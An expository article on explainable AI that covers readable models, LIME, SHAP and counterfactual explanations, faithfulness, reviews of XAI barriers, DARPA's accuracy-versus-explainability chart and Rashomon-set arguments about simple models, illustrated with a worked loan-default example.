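# Accuracy, transparency and user needs as barriers to explainable AI

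## Black-box models, simple models and explanations

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) looks for ways to help people understand how AI systems arrive at their outputs. It goes back to work on expert systems, which are programs that apply hand-written rules. It became a large field with the spread of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, trace this history in a review of 58 papers, most of them surveys. Much XAI research concerns models too complex for a person to follow. Researchers disagree about how often anyone needs such models, and about whether a short explanation of one can be true.

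### Models that a person can read

In machine learning, a model is a formula or procedure that turns inputs into an output. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions closely fit the known outcomes of past cases. A bank might train a model on its old loans, stored as tabular data with one row per borrower and one column per fact about the borrower. Given a new applicant's row, the trained model returns a probability of default. The model's accuracy is how well its predictions match the outcomes of cases outside the training data.

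A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For yes-or-no outcomes the usual version is logistic regression, where the sum is in log-odds: the natural logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. A sum of zero means a 50% risk, and a sum of z converts to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−z). Take an applicant with two missed payments, a short credit history and a steady income:

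| Step | Adds to log-odds | Running total | Risk of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −2.0 | −2.0 | 12% |
| Two missed payments | +0.9 | −1.1 | 25% |
| Short credit history | +0.4 | −0.7 | 33% |
| Steady income | −0.3 | −1.0 | 27% |

The bank refuses anyone at 20% or above, so it refuses this applicant. Anyone who has the weights can redo the sum by hand and see what led to the refusal. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason.

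A decision tree is another readable model. It applies a series of tests, such as whether an applicant has missed two or more payments or has a credit history under three years, and ends in a prediction. A person can trace the path that applies to a given applicant.

A generalised additive model (GAM) still adds up the contributions of the inputs, but it replaces each fixed weight with a curve. Under the linear model, one missed payment must add half as much as two, or 0.45, which would put an otherwise identical applicant's risk at 19% and get the loan approved. A GAM can learn that the first missed payment matters most. If its curve adds 0.7 for one missed payment, the risk is 23% and the bank refuses the loan. Each curve depends on a single input, so the bank can plot and inspect it.

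The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM with a modern training method. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) released the first implementation as part of an open-source Microsoft package. The algorithm cycles through the inputs many times. For each input, it fits a small decision tree to the remaining errors and adds a small fraction of that tree to the input's curve. The steps are so small that the order of the inputs hardly matters. After training, each curve works as a lookup table, and the model makes a prediction by looking up one number per input and adding them. An EBM can also include a few terms for pairs of inputs, which *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) still considers readable because each pair can be shown on a heatmap.

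Boosted trees are built in almost the same way but are not readable. As before, each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it, but a tree may test several inputs at once, and the prediction adds up hundreds of trees. The effect of a missed payment then depends on the other inputs, so no single curve can show it. A neural network mixes its inputs even more thoroughly, passing them through successive layers that each compute weighted sums and then apply a non-linear step.

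In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) uses "black box" for both functions that are too complicated for anyone to comprehend and functions that are proprietary. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, is a black box because its owner keeps the formula secret. The two kinds need different remedies. Publishing a secret three-line formula would make it readable, but publishing every weight of a large neural network would do little to help anyone understand it.

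A simple form also does not guarantee that a person can understand the model. Lipton points out that a linear model with many inputs, or a very deep tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He distinguishes simulatability, where a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, from decomposability, where each part has an intuitive meaning. An EBM with forty curves is decomposable, but few people could keep all the curves in mind at once. Even a single weight can mislead. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

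### Two ways to explain one decision

A feature attribution gives each input a share of the output. For the refused applicant, the shares in the table are +0.9 for missed payments, +0.4 for short history and −0.3 for steady income. These shares compare the applicant with one who has none of the three features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use the average as the comparison instead. In a linear model with independent inputs, each share is then the weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. Suppose the average applicant has half a missed payment, 30% of applicants have short histories and 80% have steady incomes. The starting point moves to about −1.90 and the shares become +0.68, +0.28 and −0.06. The share for steady income is now close to zero because most applicants have one. Both sets of shares are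 correct, and each adds up to −1.0 when combined with its starting point.

A counterfactual explanation describes how the inputs would have had to differ for the output to change. If the applicant had missed no payments, their log-odds would have been −1.9 and their risk 13%, so the bank would have made the loan. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such explanations for people affected by automated decisions. They define a counterfactual as a change to some inputs, with all others held constant, that changes the score. Ideally, the change to the inputs is as small as possible.

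Several counterfactuals can hold at once. A long credit history would have brought the same applicant to −1.4, or 19.8%, which also clears the threshold. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering more than one, since the smallest change is not always the most useful. An applicant cannot undo a missed payment but can wait for a history to lengthen. A counterfactual describes only the model, so it does not show that a longer history would make this person more likely to repay.

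### Explaining a black box from outside

If the bank switches to boosted trees, it has no weights to read off, but it can still submit any applicant, real or invented, and record the output. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, can work from inputs and outputs alone.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). For one prediction it proceeds as follows:

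1. Describe the case by features that a person understands, each either present or absent.
2. Make many altered copies of the case by switching some of those features off at random.
3. Run every copy through the black box and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how closely it resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few terms to the weighted results, and present its coefficients as the explanation.

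LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L is the squared gap between the black box f and g, summed over altered copies of the case with closeness weights π, and Ω is a penalty on the complexity of g. The fit holds only near the case, much as a short straight line can match a small stretch of a curve. Someone has to choose how wide the neighbourhood is and how many terms to allow. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the black box is strongly nonlinear even close to the case, though the user can measure how well g fits on the altered copies.

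An approximation of this kind can still be useful for finding problems that an accuracy score does not reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation of one post showed that the prediction depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

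SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the method of Lundberg and Lee, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It starts from a base prediction in which no input is known, brings in the applicant's inputs one at a time, and records how far each one moves the prediction. Since the size of a move can depend on what came before, SHAP repeats this for every possible order and averages. For input i out of M inputs, the share is

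φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are known. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive attribution meets three conditions together: the shares add up to the output, a missing input gets no share, and an input's share never falls when a change to the model leaves its contribution the same or larger.

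In the loan example, averaged shares can add up correctly for an applicant but wrongly predict the effect of a change. Suppose that in the boosted trees two missed payments alone add 0.5, a short history alone adds nothing, and the combination adds 1.3, while steady income still subtracts 0.3. The applicant is again at −1.0, or 27%. If missed payments come first, they add 0.5 and short history then adds 0.8. In the opposite order, short history adds 0 and missed payments add 1.3. The averages are 0.9 for missed payments and 0.4 for short history, the same shares as in the linear model. A reader who subtracts the 0.9 would expect a risk of 13% without the missed payments, but this model would return −2.3, or 9%.

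It is also difficult to define an "unknown" input, because most models need a value in every column. One option is to fill the gap with values from other applicants, regardless of the known inputs. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) warns that when inputs depend on each other, this produces unrealistic cases, such as a 19-year-old with a fifteen-year credit history, for which the model had little or no training data. Another option is to use only values that are plausible given the known inputs. Critics object that this confuses association with causation, according to a survey of the methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026).

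Approximating SHAP values adds further error. Exact values require 2^M combinations for M inputs, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond about 20 inputs, so the general-purpose version uses a sample of combinations. A version for tree models is exact and fast. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no feature attribution is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

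### Faithfulness

The faithfulness of an explanation is how closely it matches what the model actually does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. A program trained on loan officers' letters could explain every refusal with sensible reasons that had no connection to the model's calculation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human opinion. They also reject user performance as a test. In their invented example, a system highlights meaningful words when the model is right and punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model works.

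One common measure of an explanation is the share of cases in which a simple stand-in model gives the same output as the black box. This measure is incomplete because two models can agree for different reasons. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history but not race. Since all three correlate in the data, a stand-in that uses race could match most of the model's predictions while misdescribing how it works.

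Rudin goes further and writes that "explanations must be wrong", because one that matched the black box everywhere would be a readable model that could replace it. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, the user may not know which 10% of cases it gets wrong. This argument is strong against explanations that stand in for a whole model, but weaker against narrow statements. "Without the missed payments, the risk would have been 9%" is exactly true of the boosted trees in the example, and it is short because it covers so little. Jacovi and Goldberg expect perfect faithfulness to be out of reach and propose measuring degrees of it for particular tasks or regions of the input.

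### Words that authors use differently

Transparency means that information about a system's purpose, data, workings and limits is available. A bank that publishes the data it used to train its model and how often the model errs is being transparent, even if it doesn't tell applicants why it refused them a loan. Interpretability means that the model itself is simple enough for a person to read. An explanation is an account of a model or one of its outputs, and a complex model can have one without becoming simpler.

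Researchers do not keep to these meanings. Saeed and Omlin found no agreement on what "explainability" and "interpretability" mean. They quote three conflicting pairs of definitions and add their own, in which interpretability is how far an explanation makes sense to its audience. Jacovi and Goldberg treat the two words as synonyms. Lipton uses "transparency" to mean understanding the model's mechanism, which is closer to what others call interpretability. The risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency (*AI Risks and Trustworthiness*, 2023), pairs "transparent" with "accountable" and puts "explainable and interpretable" under a separate heading. Two papers that both report on "transparency" may therefore be about different things.

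Trust is an attitude, a person's stated or felt confidence in a system, whereas reliance is behaviour. Appropriate reliance means following a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 loans. An officer who follows it every time gets 80 right. Another officer, who accepts 70 of the 80 correct recommendations and overrules 15 of the 20 incorrect ones, gets 85 right while following the model less often. The first officer could easily score higher on a questionnaire about confidence in the model.

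*Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on people and machines, concluded that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand fully. However, in interviews and think-aloud sessions for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because of social barriers to asking a person. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) add in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that a readable model lets people decide whether to trust it, and they may well decide not to.

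### Three barriers, and two questions inside one of them

Reviews of explainable AI repeatedly identify three barriers. Accurate models may be harder to explain. Different people, such as an applicant, a loan officer and a regulator, need different explanations. Transparency does not reliably lead to trust, though many designers expect it to.

The accuracy barrier, usually called the accuracy-explanation trade-off, conflates two questions. The first is whether a simple model can predict as well as a complex one. To answer it, the bank would check the predictions of its GAM and its boosted trees against the loans that defaulted. The second is whether a short explanation of a complex model can be true. To answer that, the bank would check the explanation against the boosted trees. The defaults would be irrelevant, because an explanation can be perfectly faithful to an inaccurate model.

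Rudin is optimistic about simple models, at least for tabular data with meaningful columns, but pessimistic about explanations of complex ones. Lundberg and Lee worry that the most accurate models for large datasets are often complex, and offer SHAP as a way to keep using them. If the bank's GAM were as accurate as its boosted trees, the bank could use the GAM for lending and would not need SHAP. If the boosted trees were clearly more accurate, the bank would have to weigh the extra accuracy against having explanations that are only partly true.

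## What reviews of explainable AI list as barriers

There are now so many surveys of explainable AI that researchers have begun to review the surveys themselves. They call such a review a meta-survey or a tertiary review, because it is two steps removed from the original studies. They search databases for surveys, keep those that meet set criteria, and sort their contents. Their results depend heavily on which surveys qualify and what they choose to count.

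### How Saeed and Omlin collected the barriers

In a meta-survey, Saeed and Omlin examined which challenges and research directions existing surveys reported. They searched eight databases, including Scopus, Web of Science, IEEE Xplore and Google Scholar, for words such as "explainable" or "interpretable" together with words such as "survey", "review" or "challenge". They last searched on 16 February 2021. They included papers in English that surveyed explainable AI and discussed challenges or research directions. They found eight more papers, which were not surveys, in reference lists, bringing the total to 58. Of these, 22 dated from 2020. A journal version of the meta-survey followed in 2023.

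Saeed and Omlin list the papers that raise each challenge. For the most relevant challenges, the entries add up as follows:

| Challenge | Papers (of 58) |
|---|---|
| Formal definitions and measures | 23 |
| Teamwork between people and machines | 10 |
| Users' experience and expertise | 9 |
| Trustworthiness | 9 |
| Collaboration between disciplines | 9 |
| Trade-off between interpretability and performance | 5 |

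The most common complaint is that researchers have not agreed on what an explanation is or how to evaluate one. Only 17 papers appear under users, trustworthiness or the trade-off, and one appears under all three.

These numbers measure how often authors mention a barrier, not whether it is real or how large it is. A paper that disputes the trade-off counts the same as one that assumes it, and a rarely mentioned problem may be serious but neglected. Measuring a barrier requires other evidence, such as accuracy tests or the trust experiments that researchers have pooled in a statistical analysis.

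### Conclusions about users, trust and accuracy

Saeed and Omlin conclude that explanations should differ with users' experience and expertise. Most current methods suit people who already know machine learning. Developers should therefore identify the user before deciding what to explain, and state what the user, the system and the explanation are each meant to achieve. Users' goals also change over time, so one of the surveys recommends tracking them through diary studies, interviews and observation. These recommendations are reasonable, but they don't establish which explanation a loan officer or an applicant needs.

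Nine papers are grouped under trustworthiness, but much of the discussion there concerns fairness and accountability, such as bias in training data and who is responsible when a decision causes harm. Saeed and Omlin say that explanations can increase trust, but also that an explanation may be more persuasive than informative, leading users to trust a system that does not deserve it. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) leaves out this warning, and summarises their meta-survey as stressing that transparency is important for trust and acceptance.

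Saeed and Omlin reject the general claim that more complex models are more accurate. They write that it can fail for structured data with meaningful features, as Rudin also argues, but can hold when the relationship to be learned is complex and there are enough varied data. The source they cite for the exception is not among the 58 papers, and a search for surveys can easily miss an argument published in another form.

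Under the same heading, they raise the problem of making an explanation simple enough for its audience without leaving out essential features of the model. This problem concerns the faithfulness of explanations, not the accuracy of simple models, so the five papers cannot all be counted as supporting the view that simple models predict worse. Saeed and Omlin add that researchers cannot study the trade-off properly without standard measures of explanation quality, so progress on it depends partly on the definitions that 23 papers call for.

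### What later reviews count

Later reviews used similar searches to answer different questions. *XAIR* (2023) arranges research findings by the steps of software development, to help people who build explainable systems. *Tertiary Review on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the University of Twente, maps which types of explanation researchers have studied with which types of data and model. *Current Trends, Challenges and Techniques in XAI Field* (2024) covers 29 reviews that together analysed more than two thousand papers. In *A Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Kabir, Hossain and Andersson (2025) reviewed articles directly, not only other reviews.

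| Review | Papers included | Period covered | What it counts or describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeed and Omlin | 58, mostly surveys | Up to February 2021 | Papers that raise each challenge |
| *XAIR* | 227, from 1,327 search hits | 2018–2022 | Share of articles by research focus and field of use |
| *Tertiary Review on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* | 40, from 230 articles | 1992–2023 | Combinations of explanation type and characteristic |
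| *Current Trends, Challenges and Techniques in XAI Field* | 29 | 2019 to May 2023 | Trends, techniques and challenges |
| Kabir and colleagues | 101, from 3,173 search hits | 2022–2025 | Methods, applications and challenges |

The Twente team notes that it records what researchers have studied, whereas Saeed and Omlin record what survey authors discuss. The team's grid has 14 combinations that no one appears to have explored, such as feature-graph explanations for numerical data. An empty cell may be a topic for a new project, but it does not necessarily keep anyone from using AI.

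The percentages in *XAIR* likewise describe what researchers work on. About 44% of the articles it reviews concern the design of explanation methods, and about 5% concern human-computer interaction. This fits the complaint that researchers pay too little attention to users, although an article on methods may also discuss users. Even reviews that count challenges use different units. *Systematic Literature Review* (2025), which covers explainable AI in education, identifies 62 challenges and groups them by theme, so its total cannot be compared with a count of papers.

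The reviews agree most clearly that evaluation is a barrier. The meta-survey calls for formal measures, and *Current Trends, Challenges and Techniques in XAI Field* highlights the need to standardise evaluation, study effects on users, and involve other disciplines in work on ethics and data protection law. Kabir and colleagues list evaluation, computing demands, fairness, privacy and the fit between explanations and human abilities. They also call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "one of the most prominent challenges", but the abstract of the 29-review study does not mention it.

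Agreement among these reviews is weaker evidence than it looks. Their search periods overlap, so several may draw on the same surveys, and those surveys may cite the same original papers. *Current Trends, Challenges and Techniques in XAI Field* also found that systematic reviews of explainable AI often fail to assess the quality of the studies they include. A weak finding can then pass from a study to a review, and on to a review of reviews, without anyone checking it.

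Some reviews also assume claims that others treat as open questions. The introduction to the Twente review says that greater transparency increases trust. *XAIR* describes explanations as essential for trust in medical AI and states that interpretability usually reduces accuracy. These are background claims that neither review was designed to test, so citing them as findings would overstate the evidence for them.

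### The chart of accuracy against explainability

Many papers chart the trade-off with accuracy on one axis and explainability on the other. The best-known version comes from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, an August 2016 call for proposals for a four-year research programme, describes an "inherent tension" between the two qualities: deep learning is often the most accurate and least explainable approach, while decision trees are more explainable but less accurate.

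DARPA's slides for an industry day show this as a chart. It plots families of techniques, including neural networks, random forests, Bayesian networks and decision trees, along with a "new approach" that represents the programme's goal of more explainable models that still perform well. The explainability axis is labelled "notional", meaning that the positions are illustrative. David Gunning, the programme manager, used the same label in a November 2017 update, and Gunning and Aha (2019) also call the chart notional in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. The version that Matt Turek of DARPA showed in 2021 was still marked "notional" and dated the techniques to about 2016.

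Rudin objects that the chart is not based on any dataset and that its axes have no defined quantities. The way DARPA planned to measure explanations supports this objection. Gunning and Aha write that an explanation's effectiveness has to be assessed by how well it helps people, which requires experiments. The programme's first formal evaluations took place in autumn 2018, about a year after Gunning's slides. They were designed to compare full, partial and no explanations, along with a standard system that could not produce explanations. Such a comparison can show whether an explanation helps with a task, but it does not rank decision trees, random forests and neural networks on one scale of explainability.

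Because the chart lacks data, it is not evidence for a trade-off. A trade-off may still exist, since a simple model may predict worse on a particular task.

The single explainability axis also doesn't show how the research strategies that DARPA proposed differ. One was to develop readable models, even if they performed less well. Another, which DARPA called model induction, was to leave a black box in place and infer an approximate model from its inputs and outputs, as LIME does. A third was to change deep learning so that networks learned more explainable features or generated explanations. Readable models may be less accurate, while model induction leaves accuracy unchanged but may give unfaithful explanations.

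Versions of the chart still appear. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) include one in their survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, and write that accuracy and explainability generally move in opposite directions. They add in the caption that the chart assumes complex problems and that simple models are competitive on simpler ones. The order of the models therefore depends on the task. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026), a research paper on medical images, also includes an "Accuracy vs Interpretability" figure.

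Other researchers dispute the trade-off behind the chart. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) describes it as "widely assumed" and argues that it arises because developers treat prediction and explanation as separate goals. On this view, building a model to explain itself faithfully can make it more accurate. The paper introduces and argues for a method based on this idea, and does not show that opinion across the field has changed.

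### A proposal to stop explaining black boxes

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, go further and argue that the field has the wrong aim. Their position paper has 49 authors from universities and companies. They criticise using post-hoc explanations of complex models, especially neural networks and large language models, to win or adjust end users' trust. They don't object to readable models, and accept that explanation tools can help developers find faults.

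As part of their case, they cite studies in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, and they argue that methods intended for end users have mainly helped developers. They also cite Hoffman's analysis of 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021. Most gave shallow explanations, and few let users interact with the system and adapt it, although these features contributed most to understanding. These studies show that explanations can fail, but do not estimate how often.

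Afroogh and colleagues also argue that explaining a black box is self-defeating. An explanation that captures everything a large network does will overwhelm most users, while one that they can follow will omit or distort part of the process. The authors develop this into a formal argument about stand-in models:

1. A black box M₁ needs an explanation, so someone builds a stand-in model M₂.
2. If M₂ represents M₁ completely and faithfully, then M₁ was interpretable after all and M₂ is unnecessary.
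3. If M₂ does not, the relationship between the two models is itself opaque and needs a third model, M₃.
4. M₃ faces the same choice, so the process either makes itself unnecessary or never ends.

Step 2 resembles Rudin's argument that a perfect explanation could replace the model. Step 3 is less convincing, because a partial explanation can serve a limited purpose without another model to explain it. For example, LIME revealed that the newsgroup classifier depended on the word "Posting" without having to reproduce the whole classifier. The argument also does not apply to explanations that need no substitute model, such as counterfactuals.

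Afroogh and colleagues want experts in each field to test and certify the outputs of AI systems, instead of giving end users post-hoc explanations. Patients, children and other groups would then get help from professionals they already trust, while researchers would continue to study how models work internally. The authors compare this with acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have used for decades based on clinical tests, even though scientists don't fully understand how it works.

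This could work well where experts can check outputs against later events, as hospitals often can by comparing a predicted diagnosis with further tests. But a bank usually cannot find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. Even if the bank could certify that its model is accurate on average, the applicant would not learn from the certificate which facts led to the refusal, or gain grounds to contest it.

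## Mathematical arguments on whether simple models must be less accurate

The belief behind DARPA's chart dates back to at least 2001, when the statistician Leo Breiman argued in *Statistical Modeling* that accuracy and simplicity conflict in prediction. He called this the Occam dilemma, after Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are better. He also observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Rudin and others have since built a mathematical argument on that observation, concluding that accuracy and simplicity do not conflict for many kinds of data.

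### Breiman's evidence

Breiman compared single decision trees with random forests. He grew the single trees with CART (Classification and Regression Trees), a method that he and three co-authors had published in 1984. A random forest grows perhaps 100 trees, adds some randomness to each, and lets them vote. The forest made fewer errors on all ten datasets, though by very different margins. Five of the ten show the range:

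| Dataset | Single tree, errors (%) | Random forest, errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Glass | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 |

Breiman gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because following the votes of 100 trees is hopeless. He advised researchers to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why".

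The forest was much more accurate at recognising letters and digits, where the image nearly always determines the answer. It was only slightly more accurate on diabetes, where eight measurements leave a lot of uncertainty. The pattern is not perfect, since the forest was also 8.4 points more accurate on glass, a small dataset with high error rates.

Breiman's other observation was that many different models often predict about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four people give different accounts of the same event. A researcher who wants to predict an outcome from five of 30 variables can choose the five in about 140,000 ways. Many of the resulting equations usually come within 1% of the lowest error but lead to different conclusions about which variables matter. Breiman also found that removing 2–3% of the training cases could produce a very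 different decision tree with almost the same test error. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting points, he got 32 distinct solutions of about equal accuracy.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, show the effect in loan data from FICO. They scrambled one column at a time and measured how much worse each model's predictions became. Scrambling an external risk score raised the loss of boosted trees by 18%, but that of logistic regression by only 2%. Scrambling a measure of how much revolving credit the borrower was using raised the loss of boosted trees by 3% and that of logistic regression by 23%. The two models had similar accuracy, so an applicant could get a different explanation depending on which one the bank chose.

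### Rashomon sets and ratios

To turn the effect into mathematics, someone has to define "about equally well". Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, start with a class of models F, such as all decision trees that ask up to seven questions in a row. Each model f has an average loss L̂(f) on the training data, and f̂ is the model with the lowest loss. The Rashomon set is

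R(F, θ) = { f ∈ F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ },

where θ is a tolerance that the researcher chooses. If the bank's best model misclassifies 27% of past loans and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model in the class that misclassifies at most 28%.

The Rashomon ratio is the share of the model class that falls inside the Rashomon set. For a finite class, it is the number of models in the set divided by the number in the class. For a continuous class, it is a ratio of volumes. Both versions normally give every model equal weight. Semenova and colleagues also define a true Rashomon set, which uses the expected loss over the whole population instead of the loss on the training data. Nobody can compute the true set, because nobody has data on the whole population.

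### Why a large set can contain a simple model

Let F₂ be a complex class, such as boosted trees, and F₁ a simpler class, such as single trees. Treat each model as a point in space, and let the distance between two points measure how much the models' outputs differ. The argument has four assumptions:

1. Every model in F₁ also belongs to F₂.
2. Every complex model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within a distance δ.
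3. The loss is bounded and changes gradually. If two models are a distance d apart, their losses on any case differ by at most K × d, for some constant K.
4. The training cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a whole ball of radius δ, it contains a simple model, because there is a simple model within δ of the ball's centre. If the set contains several balls that don't overlap, each holds a different simple model. Semenova and colleagues use the packing number as a lower limit on the number of simple models in the set. The packing number is the largest number of models one can pick from the set so that every two are more than 2δ apart. A further result, which limits how much worse these simple models can do on new cases, requires the fourth assumption.

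The assumption that complex models have close simple neighbours matters most. Suppose K is 1, δ is 0.02 and θ is 0.05. The best complex model has a simple neighbour within 0.02, and by the third assumption that neighbour's loss is at most 0.02 higher. This is less than θ, so the neighbour is in the set, whatever the set's size. When complex models have close simple neighbours, the size of the set mainly affects how many good simple models there are, not whether there is one.

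The argument therefore depends mostly on the second assumption. Rudin and colleagues defend it by noting that small trees can approximate larger ones, and that any boosted-tree model is equivalent to one deeper tree. But a single tree that reproduces hundreds of boosted trees might be far too deep for anyone to read, so the equivalence does not show that a readable tree can closely match the boosted model.

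The third assumption also excludes the most familiar measure of accuracy, the number of errors. This number does not generally change gradually, because a tiny change to a model can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Another of their theorems does without gradual change. It assumes that the true Rashomon set, with tolerance γ, contains at least one simple model, which nobody has to identify. The researcher picks the simple model with the lowest training loss. With probability at least 1 − ε, that training loss is no more than

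L(f₂*) + γ + b√(ln(1/ε) / 2n),

where L(f₂*) is the expected loss of the best complex model, b is the largest possible loss on one case and n is the number of training cases. With 10,000 cases, a tolerance of one point and 99% confidence, the simple model's training error is at most 2.5 points above the best complex model's expected error.

The set can be small for this to apply, at least in an artificial case that Semenova and colleagues work out. If the simple class is a random sample of 100,000 models from the complex class, a Rashomon ratio of 0.0053% gives a 99% chance that the guarantee holds.

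Measured ratios are far smaller than 0.0053%. Semenova and colleagues estimated them on 38 datasets, using trees of depth seven and a tolerance of five percentage points. The ratios they call large were around 10⁻³⁷%. By the same formula, a ratio of that size would require more than 10³⁹ simple models, but there are only about 3 × 10¹¹ full trees of depth three on 20 yes-or-no inputs. The reassuring figure of 0.0053% is therefore a poor guide to real datasets, although this does not refute the theory, because real simple models are not a random sample of complex ones.

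In the experiments, wherever the ratio was large by the standard of the datasets tested, five algorithms of different complexity scored within about five points of each other. Semenova and colleagues therefore suggest running several algorithms, and searching for a simple model if they all do about equally well. This is a useful rule of thumb, but five points is a wide margin when a bank that makes 100,000 loans a year would care about a difference of one.

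### From noisy outcomes to simpler models

If large Rashomon sets are common, one possible reason is noise, meaning that the recorded inputs do not fully determine the outcome. For example, two borrowers with identical rows in a bank's table may have different outcomes because one loses a job.

If 20% of the labels in a dataset are flipped at random, a model that predicts every true label correctly will match only 80% of the recorded labels, so no model's expected accuracy can exceed 80%. On 1,000 test cases, the standard error of that score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1000), which means it typically varies by about 1.3 points from one test sample to another.

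The flips also shrink the differences between models. A model that predicts 98% of the true labels correctly will match 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 78.8% of the recorded ones, so it trails a perfect model by 1.2 points instead of 2. That gap is smaller than the standard error of either score.

Noise of this kind makes a simple model's disadvantage smaller and harder to detect, but does not remove it. If the researcher tests both models on the same 1,000 cases, the models disagree on about 20, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.45 percentage points. A careful comparison would often detect the gap, and a lender with a million loans would detect it easily.

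Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe how noise can lead an analyst to a simpler model:

1. Noise makes the loss more variable. A model that gets 10% of the true labels wrong will get 26% of the recorded labels wrong after 20% random flips. The variance of its loss, which is the error rate times one minus the error rate, rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
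2. More variable losses make training results a worse guide to new cases.
3. The analyst notices the problem through cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. The analyst then switches to a simpler class, such as shallower trees.
4. The simpler class has a higher Rashomon ratio, so a larger share of its models are close to the best. By the argument from balls and neighbours, an even simpler model may do about as well.

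The second step rests on a bound. For every model in the true Rashomon set, with probability at least 1 − δ (here a small probability, not a distance), the expected loss exceeds the training loss by at most

(2 / 3n) ln(N/δ) + √((2σ² / n) ln(N/δ)),

where N is the number of models in the set and σ² is the largest variance of the loss among them. Take 1,000 cases, a million models and 99% confidence. If the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.19, as in the first step, the bound grows from about 7.0 to 9.6 points. With 100,000 cases the noisy figure would be only about 0.9 points. An analyst with a lot of data is therefore under much less pressure to simplify.

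For the third step, Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real datasets and used cross-validation to choose the depth of CART trees. The best depth fell as noise increased, and so did the best number of trees in boosted models. But a boosted model reduced to 100 trees is still a black box. The experiment shows that the best model becomes simpler as noise increases, but it doesn't show that the model becomes simple enough for a person to read.

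The fourth step holds even though a smaller class contains fewer good models, because the number of bad models grows faster than the number of good ones as trees get deeper. Semenova and colleagues prove this for full trees on yes-or-no inputs, under conditions they consider typical in practice. One condition is that there are enough uninformative inputs, so that trees built only from them fall outside the Rashomon set. Another is that in every leaf of every tree in the set, correct cases outnumber incorrect ones by at least θ times the size of the dataset. With 1,000 cases and a tolerance of five points, each leaf needs a surplus of at least 50 correct cases, so no tree in the set can have more than 20 leaves. The proof therefore covers deep trees only if the tolerance is small. The team also computed the ratios directly for trees on 14 datasets and linear models on six, and the ratios fell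 as the models became more complex.

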